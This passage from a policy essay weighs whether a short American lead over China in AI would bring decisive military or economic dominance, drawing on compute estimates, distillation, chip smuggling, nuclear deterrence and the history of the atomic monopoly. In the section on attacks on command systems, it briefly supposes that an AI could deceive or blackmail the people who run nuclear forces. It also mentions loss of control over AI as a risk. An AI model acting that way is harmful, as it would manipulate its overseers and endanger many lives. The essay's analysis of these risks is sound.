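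Other parts of China's supply are uncertain too. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the chips that Chinese companies import, smuggle, make at home and rent, and estimates a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Even if the United States had every other AI chip in the world, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would be about six to one, or between three and ten to one across that range. An estimate of 16 to one therefore probably leaves out some of what ChinaTalk counts, or includes the many chips that American companies have bought since.

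The gap in production is much wider. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) estimated that Huawei, China's main chip designer, would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, even on generous assumptions about its factories. If China had only its own chips, the gap in total compute would gradually approach the gap in production, but 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's compute at the end of 2027.

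National compute totals can also mislead, because individual companies build the models. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as a leading Chinese one. He thinks this might make the American company's research only 1.9 times as fast if both had equally capable AI, since doubling the number of experiments doesn't double the rate of discovery. The national ratio matters more when comparing how many AI workers each country can run, and it would also matter more if China's government made its companies pool their chips.

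### How followers catch up

Based on compute alone, researchers cited by 80,000 Hours would expect China to be about 13 months behind, but something else appears to have halved that gap. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that a method of catching up only narrows the gap if it helps the follower more than the leader. Several methods could do this, but some would stop working if the leader's AI began to improve very quickly.

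**Published ideas.** A follower can read the leader's papers, or learn that something is possible and work out how to do it. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several companies built their own within months. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, in seven months. These cases are good evidence that ideas spread quickly. But the leader also reads its rivals' papers, and Epoch doubts that copying ideas can make up for having a tenth of the compute. In a rapid takeoff, the leader could stop publishing, and a follower that learned of a new method might still need three months to train a model with it.

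**Open weights** give a follower a finished model to build on. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, reports that developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. She argues that this openness helps Chinese companies work close to the frontier with few chips. But Chinese companies learn mostly from one another this way, since American companies keep their best models closed. Open weights therefore better explain why China has several strong companies than how those companies keep up with American ones. The leader in a takeoff would be unlikely to release the weights of its best model, and Alibaba has become less willing to release its own.

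**Distillation.** Chinese companies clearly use American models' outputs for training on a large scale, though most of the evidence comes from American companies that want to stop them. Helen Toner (2026) told the Senate that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all reported this. Anthropic attributed over 16 million exchanges, through more than 24,000 accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic later said that Alibaba had exchanged 151 million messages with Claude in three months.

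The number of messages doesn't show how much the copying helped. Epoch looked at smaller models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1. One with 32 billion parameters nearly matched R1 on a mathematics test (94 percent against 97) but did worse on difficult science questions (62 percent against 72). The smallest model got only 34 percent on the science questions. From this and other patchy evidence, Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the compute a company needs by a factor of several, but probably not by a factor of ten. It also can't fully replace a company's own reinforcement learning.

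According to 80,000 Hours, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that distillation closes about half the gap, as much as giving Chinese companies four times as many chips would. This fits the other figures. If a ratio of 16 to one puts China 13 months behind, and every doubling of the ratio adds equally to the lag, each doubling adds 3.25 months. Four times as many chips would cut the ratio to four to one and the lag to 6.5 months, the figure 80,000 Hours reports.

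But the ratio between leading companies may matter more than the ratio between countries. At Parrack's ratio of 3.5 to one, the same rule gives a lag of about six months without any distillation. Stopping distillation might then do much less for the American lead than the Institute's estimate suggests. In a takeoff, the leader could stop distillation anyway by not releasing its best model, though it would lose the revenue from selling access.

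A rival that steals a model's weights gets all of its abilities at once, so theft could close the gap even in a very fast takeoff. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take models or research secrets overnight. He cites a 2024 RAND report and says that the leading companies aren't on course to secure themselves against a state. This is evidence of a serious weakness, but it doesn't establish that anyone has stolen a frontier model. A thief would also need chips to run the stolen model. With a ninth of America's compute, China could run only about a ninth as many copies, and its copy would soon be out of date if the original kept improving itself.

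**Staff movement.** Researchers who change jobs take unpublished knowledge with them. The heads of AI at Moonshot and Tencent both returned to China from the United States, but most of their peers haven't. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research organization GovAI, cites a study of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom still did in 2025. She says that Chinese companies pay about an eighth as much as American ones. Epoch found a smaller difference for junior researchers, who earn about twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic as at DeepSeek after adjusting for prices. But one well-informed person may be able to pass on a crucial method in an afternoon, so staff movement could help a follower catch up even during a takeoff, if the follower had enough chips to use the method.

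**Smuggled chips.** Customs records and criminal cases provide fairly strong evidence that AI chips are being smuggled into China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Enforcement seems to help. According to 80,000 Hours, Chinese server imports from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent after Malaysia began to require export permits for AI chips. Smugglers may have found other routes, though. New shipments would probably arrive too slowly to matter in a takeoff of a few months, but chips already in China would still be useful.

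**Chips rented abroad.** American law restricts the sale of advanced chips to China but doesn't stop Chinese companies from using them remotely in other countries. 80,000 Hours reports that in 2025, four engineers flew suitcases full of hard drives from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models in Southeast Asia too. There is strong evidence that Chinese companies rent chips abroad, but how many they rent is very uncertain. In a takeoff, a company could rent more chips much faster than it could smuggle them. But the United States might be able to cut off access just as quickly, and American companies would want the same chips.

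### DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and many people concluded that China had caught up. Epoch estimates that training R1 took about a tenth of the compute used for o1, though its figure for o1 is speculative. Epoch also thinks many claims about R1's low cost are exaggerated.

Published ideas probably contributed more to DeepSeek's R1 model than access to American chips, though DeepSeek needed both. OpenAI had shown that a model could become much better by learning to reason at length, and DeepSeek found a way to do this with limited public information. DeepSeek also had original ideas, including a more efficient method of reinforcement learning. It then published R1's weights, which allowed others to build on the model. Baidu, another Chinese company, dropped its policy of keeping its models closed and cited DeepSeek as a reason.

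At its release, R1 was close to the best American models. It scored 139.3 on Epoch's index, five points above Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from the previous October. Eleven days later, OpenAI released o3-mini, which scored 141. The gap then widened. In December 2025, DeepSeek's V3.2 scored 144.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released a few weeks earlier, scored 154. No Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released that April.

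A possible explanation from Epoch is that reasoning brought a much larger gain in efficiency than most innovations, and companies were still working out how to use it. A company that learned quickly could get close to the frontier with far less compute. Once the leaders had also mastered the method, their larger supply of chips gave them an advantage again. A rapid takeoff might create more openings like this if AI kept discovering new methods, but a follower would have to learn about each one and use it before the leader moved on to the next.

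JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* cites R1 as an example of a release that suddenly revealed where the AI competition stood, which governments and companies have little reason to disclose. The reaction to R1 also shows how easily one release can mislead people. China had come close to the frontier faster than many expected, but a close result in January did not reliably indicate how large the gap would be in December.

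### Whether America could be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) claims that "it may be possible to lock in a 12-24 month lead" over China by 2028. It asks the US government to act against smuggling, the use of chips abroad and distillation, and to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. In its good scenario, American companies are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028 and the gap is growing. China doesn't get models like theirs until 2029 or 2030. In its bad scenario, China is only a few months behind, roughly as it is now. Anthropic expects China to do more damage in that scenario partly because it adopts AI faster.

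The rule of 3.25 months for each doubling gives a rough idea of what such a lead would require, assuming that distillation has stopped and that only the ratio of compute matters.

| US advantage in compute | Basis | Implied lead |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 to 1 | Leading companies, Parrack | 6 months |
| 9 to 1 | Countries, Parrack | 10 months |
| 11 to 1 | Countries after tighter controls, a study that Anthropic cites | 11 months |
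| 16 to 1 | Countries, 80,000 Hours | 13 months |
| 50 to 1 | New computing power each country makes, 80,000 Hours | 18 months |
| About 170 to 1 | What a 24-month lead would need | 24 months |

A lead of about a year therefore looks possible if the national ratio is the right one to use and the government can enforce the restrictions. A two-year lead would require a compute advantage more than three times the current gap in production. Total compute also changes more slowly than production, and in 2028 Chinese companies will still have the chips they own now.

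Anthropic argues that companies with more compute can run more experiments, find better algorithms and use better AI to build the next models. This is the second premise of the argument about short leads, and it gives Anthropic a reason to expect a larger lead than the table implies, because the lead could grow faster than the ratio of chips. Epoch also thinks the gap between American and Chinese models is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years and may widen, though it is less sure about later years.

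The record so far gives less support to the upper half of Anthropic's range. Between 2023 and 2025, China was never more than 14 months behind on Epoch's index, and it was that far behind only when its companies were just reaching GPT-4's level. The policies are also uncertain. In January 2026, the House voted 369 to 22 to restrict remote access to American chips, but the Senate hadn't passed the bill when Anthropic published its paper in May. The administration approved the sale of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip to China that same January, although Beijing told its companies to hold off buying it. Chinese companies have also bought more than a million graphics cards that fall just under the export limits.

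Anthropic also competes with the Chinese companies whose access it wants to restrict. Its proposals might still be good, and it says only that such a lead "may be possible." But a government that planned on a 24-month lead would be relying on the most optimistic end of an estimate from a company with a stake in the policy.

### Whether companies pull away from one another

The top place on Epoch AI's index changed hands four times between November 2025 and March 2026. Google took the lead in November with Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI passed it in December, Google was back in front by late February, and OpenAI retook first place in March. These changes count against the prediction in Anthropic's 2023 pitch that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would become too hard to catch, because first place should then be getting harder to take.

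Some of these changes are too small to mean much. In Epoch's May 2026 data, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 is 0.3 points ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, but each score is uncertain by several points. In its December 2025 data, Gemini was ahead by two points. The leading companies were often too close for the index to rank them reliably, which is evidence against any of them having a large lead in publicly released models.

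Companies that were far behind have also recovered. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored about 14 points below OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. A year later, Meta's Muse Spark was less than three points behind the best public model. Elon Musk's xAI reached the level of o3 in July 2025 with Grok 4, but GPT-5 beat it the following month, even though Epoch thinks Grok 4 used far more training compute. These examples suggest that a rich company can catch up with the frontier by spending heavily, but that more compute doesn't guarantee first place.

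Few companies can afford to try to catch up. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and OpenAI spent even more. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. The Next Web (2026) reports that private investment in AI is 23 times as high in the United States as in China, though this leaves out much of the Chinese government's funding. Frontier companies will soon use data centers that each cost tens of billions of dollars. The pitch's prediction is therefore most plausible if it means that a small group of companies will leave the rest behind because they can pay for more compute. Within that group, a lead of a few weeks gives a company little lasting protection.

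The public record could still hide a real lead. A company that was far ahead could release a model just good enough to take first place, keep a better one for its own research, and look no different on Epoch's index from a company in a close race. Some evidence suggests that companies hold models back. scaling01 estimated that Anthropic's publicly available models were improving by 18 points a year on the index by July 2026. Including Mythos Preview, which only selected partners could use, raises this to 25. OpenAI's figure was 14. But one model has a large effect on these trends, and OpenAI had unreleased models of its own.

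A proper test would compare the companies' best internal models on the same date and measure how fast each company's research was progressing. METR's October assessment did part of this for Anthropic. Without similar access to OpenAI, Google and the leading Chinese companies, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's acceleration has put it further ahead or its rivals have sped up just as much.

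## Whether an AI lead would bring military and economic dominance

A country with the best AI would still have to turn it into weapons, wealth or influence before it could dominate other countries. The argument's fourth premise is that the country could do this, and the fifth is that it could then use its power to stay ahead. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by Jacob Stokes for the Washington think tank CNAS, assumes that AGI will arrive and finds that it "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". AGI would have to do particular valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives.

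Stokes describes five ways AGI could shift power between the United States and China: economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, loss of control over AI, and the political effects of these changes. The argument about short leads relies mostly on growth and military capabilities. The other three might weaken the leader. A country could end up worse off for developing AGI first if it lost control of its AI, or if job losses to AI turned its people against one another.

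### The case for military dominance

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive militarily as the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in 1991, because he expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. By his account, Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and its soldiers had had plenty of time to dig in. The coalition had no real advantage in numbers, but its military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, with guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and better sensors. It won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 292 soldiers and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 soldiers and over 3,000 tanks.

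His comparison fits a lead of years better than a lead of months. If a decade brings a century of progress, two or three years bring 20 or 30 years of progress, but six months bring only about five. The coalition also had its weapons in service, with trained crews, before the war began, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

In *AI and International Security* (2026), Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at OpenAI use the same rate of progress. They imagine that AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times as fast from 2030, so that by 2040 the science has advanced by a hundred years. The US Navy plans to build 12 Columbia-class submarines. Before the last one went on its first patrol, the science of finding submarines would already be 50 years past the level expected at the end of that submarine's service life.

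The paper presents this as a scenario for planners and doesn't predict that it will happen. Very few measurements exist of how much AI speeds up science, according to the paper, and the opinions it quotes are far apart. Microsoft's chief executive wants to fit the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25, while Narayanan and Kapoor warn that AI could slow science by making good predictions from wrong theories, so that researchers keep those theories longer.

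### What nuclear deterrence depends on

Aschenbrenner claims that a leader with superintelligence could destroy a rival's nuclear forces without suffering significant casualties. This claim matters because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. The political scientist James Fearon rejects it in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from the research organization RAND. He uses "AGI" for everything from today's models to superintelligence, so he intends his argument to apply even to extremely capable AI.

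Fearon starts from the strategist Thomas Schelling's point, made in the 1960s, that nuclear weapons changed international politics because a country can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy. Before 1945, a country like that would have been almost helpless against a great power unless it had a strong ally. Its nuclear weapons now make it quite safe from invasion. America's thousands of extra warheads make little difference, provided that some of North Korea's would survive an attack and let it retaliate, which strategists call a second-strike capability.

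To overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent, a leader would have to destroy or disable practically all of the rival's weapons before launch, or stop practically all of them afterwards.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Missiles in fixed silos are easy to find, but submarines and truck-mounted launchers are much harder. AI would have to locate all of them at about the same time and track them until the attacker's weapons arrived. Aschenbrenner expects better sensors and analysis to find even the quietest submarines. He also imagines millions of mouse-sized drones that sneak into a rival's territory and sabotage its launchers.

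Pruet and colleagues describe one way AI might help find submarines. Superconducting sensors can detect the slight magnetic disturbance a metal hull causes, and they would be easier to use at sea if they worked at higher temperatures. Researchers are using AI to look for superconductors that do, but haven't confirmed a breakthrough. Even with the right material, a navy would have to manufacture the sensors, spread them over vast areas of ocean, and have weapons close enough to each submarine to sink it before it could fire.

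The attack also has to work almost perfectly. Suppose a rival has 100 launchers and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 100 is only 37 percent. At 99.9 percent per launcher, it rises to 90 percent, which still leaves a one in ten chance of losing at least one city.

A government would also need to know these percentages, and Fearon doubts that it could. The attack would consist of thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could rehearse it against a real opponent. AI might improve the simulations, but it would be very hard to tell whether they had become more accurate or just more convincing. Edward Geist, whose book on AI and nuclear war Fearon cites, argues that combining the data from so many sensors may be beyond any possible computer.

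The defender has many countermeasures, such as building decoys, keeping bombers in the air, and hiding weapons in bunkers. If the oceans became transparent, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, out of reach of enemy navies. Some of these steps would take years. But in a takeoff of a few months, an attacker wouldn't have time to fill the oceans with new sensors either, and a defender can disperse its bombers and trucks in hours or days.

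### Missile defense

Aschenbrenner illustrates what better technology can do with an Iranian attack on Israel, in which Israel and its allies reportedly intercepted 99 percent of about 300 missiles. At that rate, three of 300 nuclear warheads would get through. He expects the rate to improve, and thinks robot factories could eventually build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. The AI would have to tell real warheads from decoys within minutes, and the leader would have to build the factories first, then the interceptors, radars and satellites.

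Fearon considers a perfect defense even harder than a perfect first strike, because the rival can design its weapons to get around the defense. Hypersonic missiles and weapons in partial orbit can change course unpredictably. A rival could even choose their routes at random, and no amount of intelligence would make an unobserved random choice predictable. Decoys cheaply multiply the number of targets.

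The rival might also stop relying on missiles. It could smuggle small nuclear devices into the leader's cities, as traffickers smuggle drugs, or release underwater drones near major ports. Russia has developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently partly because it was worried about American missile defenses. Such countermeasures would preserve deterrence, but a world with nuclear devices hidden in cities would be far more dangerous for everyone. Fearon accepts that AI could set off a costly arms race of this kind without giving anyone dominance.

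He mostly treats first strikes and missile defense separately, but a leader could combine them, and then neither would have to be perfect. If an attack destroyed 99 percent of 100 single-warhead launchers and a defense stopped 95 percent of whatever the rest fired, the chance of a warhead getting through would be about 5 percent. A reckless government might accept that risk. But the calculation leaves out smuggled weapons and assumes that both percentages are right, when nobody has tested either.

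### Attacks on command systems

Hacking requires far less construction than ocean sensors or interceptors, so it is the method best suited to a lead of months. Aschenbrenner suggests that the first superintelligent systems might be able to shut down a rival's armed forces before the AI was used more widely. To defeat a nuclear deterrent, the AI would have to get into the systems that carry launch orders, remain undetected, and disable all of those systems at the right moment.

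Fearon points out that this would work only for a while. Before the rival restored contact with its forces, the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government, so it would still need many of the missiles, aircraft and sensors that a conventional first strike requires. A virus that damaged the weapons themselves might give the attacker more time.

The main countermeasure is an air gap, which keeps a system physically disconnected from outside networks. Nuclear forces already use air gaps extensively, and a worried government could use them more strictly, along with strong encryption and random codes printed on paper. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, say that many nuclear systems in China, the United States and Russia are not networked.

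Air gaps can fail, as when the Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant that had no internet connection. AI could also deceive or blackmail the people who run the system. Fearon says he isn't sure what anyone could do if it could brainwash or extort key officers or national leaders. He treats this as close to science fiction, but ordinary blackmail isn't, and AI might make it easier. A government that feared losing contact with its forces could let commanders launch on their own authority. That would protect the deterrent but raise the risk of accidental nuclear war.

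### What deterrence would not protect

Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more. Kim Jong Un probably cares more about staying in power than any foreign government cares about removing him.

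On this view, a country with swarms of AI-controlled drones still couldn't safely invade China or force it to give up something vital, but it could win smaller contests. Fearon notes that drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and he thinks early users of military AI might seize or defend marginal territory in the same way. Better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He guesses that AI will favor defenders overall, because attackers have to cross open ground and better sensors make them easier to hit. But he concedes that if only one side could clear its own networks of intruders and disable the other's communications, that side could gain a great deal in a conventional war, at least for a time.

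Fearon concludes that reaching AGI first wouldn't bring a sudden leap in military power large enough to justify panic or very dangerous policies. He worries more that AI will help terrorists make biological weapons and help small groups spread propaganda that destroys public trust. He thinks the United States and China might have a common interest in keeping biological weapons from terrorists, though the research would be hard to monitor. He expects cooperation against propaganda to be even harder.

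His argument is strong against the claim that a short lead would bring decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a superiority large enough for world domination. Defenders of that claim have to explain how a government could become confident enough to attack. His argument is much weaker against the claim that a leader could gain a durable advantage. Most countries have no nuclear weapons and would have to rely on allies. North Korea is safe from invasion, but few governments would want to trade places with it. If China or the United States ended up in a similar position, able to prevent its own conquest but do little else, its leaders would surely feel that they had lost.

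### From inventions to working armies

An invention doesn't make an army stronger until factories produce it and soldiers learn to use it. In *Engines of Power* (2021), the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe compare AI with electricity. Both have uses throughout the economy, and such general-purpose technologies have tended to change military power slowly as they spread. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum draw on this history to question whether AI could quickly bring military dominance. Military strength still depends mainly on large numbers of important weapons, such as drones, and robotics has progressed more slowly than AI models.

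Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military effect depends mostly on how well the armed forces absorb it. He compared a military that can't absorb it to someone who sits down to a feast with his jaw wired shut. Fearon expects similar delays, because even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, training and thousands of decisions by people who often want different things. He thinks the biggest military gains may go to the country that best uses AI to make its defense industry more productive, and that this depends more on politics and organization than on the AI itself. That country might not be the one with the best models. Amodei also feared this when he wrote that China could do more with equal AI.

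Aschenbrenner answers that AI will do the manufacturing too. Unlike electricity, superintelligence might be able to redesign factories, and robots could then build more robots. This could eventually make diffusion much faster than in the past. But people would have to build the first robots in existing factories, and a short lead might end before new factories produced many weapons.

Slow diffusion doesn't rule out eventual dominance. Pruet and colleagues mention the marine chronometer, a clock that let sailors work out their longitude. Its makers intended it for trade, but it also helped European navies reach countries that had been safe from them. However, the history of these technologies does make a change of that size within months less likely.

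### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country that leads in AI might not need a war to become dominant. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, an essay from the research group Forethought, considers whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage just by becoming much richer than everyone else. If all countries grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes never change. But if AGI makes growth rates keep rising, the country that starts first will pull further and further ahead. According to Forethought's summary, that country could eventually produce more than 99 percent of the world's output, but only if it tried hard to.

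How quickly this could happen depends on how fast other economies grow. If a country with a quarter of world output started to grow at 30 percent a year, roughly what Aschenbrenner considers plausible, while the others continued at 3 percent, it would overtake the rest of the world combined in just under five years and reach 99 percent of world output in about 25. If the others also started growing at 30 percent a year after one year, the country's share of world output would rise to about 30 percent and stay there.

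Accelerating growth makes a one-year head start matter more. Suppose output follows the formula 1/(T − t) from the growth models, which becomes infinite on date T, and the rest of the world is a year behind. The leader's output would equal everyone else's combined six months before T, but would reach 99 percent of the world total only about a day before T, when the formula would surely no longer describe any real economy. Forethought's result therefore holds only if acceleration lasts a long time or rivals stay behind for much longer than a year.

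Whether growth will accelerate that much is uncertain. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) examines nine objections, including regulation and shortages in production, and finds most of them unlikely to be decisive. It calls explosive growth plausible if AI can replace human labor in general, but says nobody should be highly confident of it.

An AI leader could also lack the other things that growth requires. RAND has modeled a contest between two economies that can differ in how good their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have. In the model, better AI encourages wider use, experience from that use improves the AI, and the profits pay for more hardware. A country that is ahead in AI but short of hardware may struggle to start this cycle. The United States has far more AI chips than China, but robot factories also need electricity. Aschenbrenner himself points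 out that China built roughly as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total.

*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* also sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader. A commenter on the LessWrong copy thinks that even a small nation could outgrow the rest of the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, provided that nobody attacked or blockaded it. That is a big condition, because governments that expected their share of the world economy to shrink to 1 percent would have strong reasons to interfere while they still could.

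### How large a lead would have to be

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum picture AI progress as a series of levels. Advocates of racing seem to assume that at some level, AI will give its owner a decisive advantage over a rival only one level behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a decisive advantage may instead require a much larger lead, such as being at level 30 while the rival is at level 15.

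They doubt that anyone will get that far ahead. Extra compute and data bring diminishing returns, so catching up with the frontier is easier than advancing it. Rivals can steal models and may sabotage or attack a project that seems about to win. An intelligence explosion could open a large gap, but it would also make people more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no country would have the advantage. They don't consider any of these points conclusive, and accept that better security or rapid gains in algorithms could prove them wrong.

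Small differences could still matter in some kinds of conflict. Pruet and colleagues give the example of planning, where a move that looks good four steps ahead may turn out to be a trap at the fifth. If one side's AI can reliably plan five steps ahead and the other's only four, the first side can set traps that the second will keep walking into. This kind of advantage would appear suddenly. It might win a battle or a negotiation, but it wouldn't by itself produce the sensors and missiles needed to disarm a nuclear power.

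Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple game to show how these doubts affect the case for racing. Two countries each decide whether to race, and higher numbers stand for better outcomes.

| Outcome for one country | Usual case for racing | After their objections |
|---|---|---|
| It races and the rival doesn't | 4 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| The rival races and it doesn't | 0 | 0 |

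In the usual case, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign a lower value to a mutual race because they think it makes catastrophes such as nuclear war and loss of control more likely. They also assign a lower value to racing alone because they think a decisive advantage is less likely than advocates of racing believe. Under these assumptions, a country gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back.

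With their numbers, however, racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. To recommend restraint, they must also claim that one country's restraint makes the other's more likely. They make this claim and propose agreements, inspections and perhaps deterrence to support it. They also suggest that human extinction could be much worse than a rival's victory. If so, the value of a mutual race might fall below zero, in which case a country should hold back even when its rival races. The table doesn't include that possibility.

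### What a leader would do with its year

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern asks what the United States would do if it built AGI a year before China. China would know that AGI was possible and would start a crash program to build its own. The United States could hack that program, bomb it, try to buy China off by sharing the technology, or do nothing and enjoy a year of very fast growth before Chinese AGI arrived. Gwern suspects governments would avoid the drastic options and choose something easier that didn't solve the problem. Asking the AGI for a plan wouldn't help if the government had already refused to carry out every plan that would work.

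Arbel and Tokson, two law professors, make a similar objection to the idea of a race. The race to the Moon ended when someone landed there, but AI has no finish line. They argue that a country could win permanently only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research and monitoring that country indefinitely, or threatening it with annihilation. If officials have something like this in mind, the public should hear about it.

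This goes a little too far. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some countries have led in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines for decades without conquering anyone. They argue that AI is different because ideas leak easily, whereas those industries depend on huge investments and practical knowledge that is hard to copy. But America's lead in AI also depends partly on chips. The more it does, the more AI resembles those industries, and the easier it is to imagine a leader that stays ahead without a final victory.

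Aschenbrenner's plan for the year is for the United States and its allies to use their lead to enforce safety rules on the rest of the world, as America did when it offered help with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for limits on nuclear weapons. The precedent is weaker than it sounds, because the main nonproliferation treaty dates from 1968, nearly two decades after the United States lost its monopoly on the bomb, and the Soviet Union helped to negotiate it. As Fearon says, the two rivals had come to see that they shared an interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States needed the Soviet Union to want the rules too, because the American lead wasn't enough to impose them.

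### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from the summer of 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. This 49-month gap is one of the longest in Bostrom's list of Cold War technology races, and it is the closest historical test of what a temporary monopoly on a powerful technology can achieve.

Getting the atomic bomb first clearly helped the United States in the war with Japan, although historians still disagree about whether the bombs were necessary to end the war. In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen notes that the Second World War would surely have gone differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the bomb first. He is less sure that coming second, third or fourth mattered much in the Cold War.

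After 1945, the American nuclear monopoly probably reassured Western Europe, where the Soviet Union had a much larger army, but it didn't make the Soviet Union obey. Stalin tightened his control of Eastern Europe, communists took over Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin. The Americans and British supplied the city by air for almost a year until Stalin lifted the blockade, but the United States never used its bombs to force him out of the countries he already held.

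The United States also did not use its nuclear weapons to stop the Soviet nuclear program. It proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, but the Soviet Union refused. Some Americans favored attacking before the Soviet Union had its own bomb. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* cites the mathematician John von Neumann, who wanted to bomb Moscow without delay. His plan might in theory have preserved the American monopoly, but in Gwern's view it was never going to happen.

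The United States had practical as well as moral reasons not to attack the Soviet Union while it alone had the bomb. It had only about a dozen bombs in mid-1947 and about 50 a year later. It couldn't be sure of finding the Soviet facilities, and the Soviet army might have responded by overrunning Western Europe. Few Americans wanted another world war. Officials also thought they had more time than they did. American intelligence considered 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, partly because it didn't know how much Soviet spies had learned from the Manhattan Project. A country with a lead in AI could also underestimate how soon its rival will catch up, especially if the rival has stolen its research.

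In some respects, AI might give its owner a bigger advantage than the bomb did. AI may speed up its own improvement, which the bomb couldn't do, so a four-year lead during a takeoff would mean a far wider gap. The United States had few bombs, but a country with enough chips could run millions of copies of its best AI. An American president would have had to kill a great many people to stop the Soviet program in 1948, but hacking a rival's data centers might kill nobody, so a government would be more willing to do it.

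In other respects, an AI leader would be in a weaker position than the United States was when only it had the bomb. The Soviet Union couldn't retaliate with nuclear weapons before 1949, but China can now. The American nuclear monopoly also lasted four years, while the measured US lead over China in AI is usually well under one. Dan Wang, a writer quoted by Roggeveen, expects Chinese companies to follow closely if an American one builds superintelligence, so he doubts that the United States could keep a monopoly on it, just as it couldn't keep one on the bomb. CNAS similarly assumes that coming second wouldn't mean permanent defeat, since it recommends that the United States prepare to copy or steal AGI if China builds it first.

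## How rivals act when they expect the winner to take all

A government that expects the first country with superintelligence to dominate all others may race, spy, sabotage or go to war, even if a short lead would actually bring little advantage. The danger depends partly on whether China's leaders also hold this belief.

### What Chinese leaders and companies believe

Chinese officials mostly don't seem to expect a sudden and decisive winner. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND researcher Michael Mazarr says that most reports on official thinking in China agree on this. He says officials see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model, and they expect open models, even less powerful ones, to win China influence around the world in the long run. China's main plan for AI has a similar emphasis.

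Xi Jinping asked four questions in his speech to the 2026 World AI Conference: how people should live with machines that begin to think, how to ensure safety when algorithms take part in decisions, how governance can keep up, and how everyone can benefit as gaps widen. None of them concerns who gets to AGI first. Ai Zhiqiang and Zhu Lingling, two academics at Huzhou Normal University, quote the speech in *弥合数智鸿沟 推动人工智能普惠发展* (roughly, "Bridge the digital divide and promote AI that benefits everyone"), a 2026 article in the state newspaper *Guangming Daily*. They worry that AI's spread will leave developing countries on the margins. They want other countries to train policymakers and help build networks there, and they call for precautions against losing control of AI.

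Only Xi's questions are an official position here. The article is a fair guide to approved language, since Ai also belongs to a research center on Xi's political thought, but two academics don't set policy. Xi was also speaking to an international audience, and a government that secretly hoped to dominate the world would have good reason to talk about sharing.

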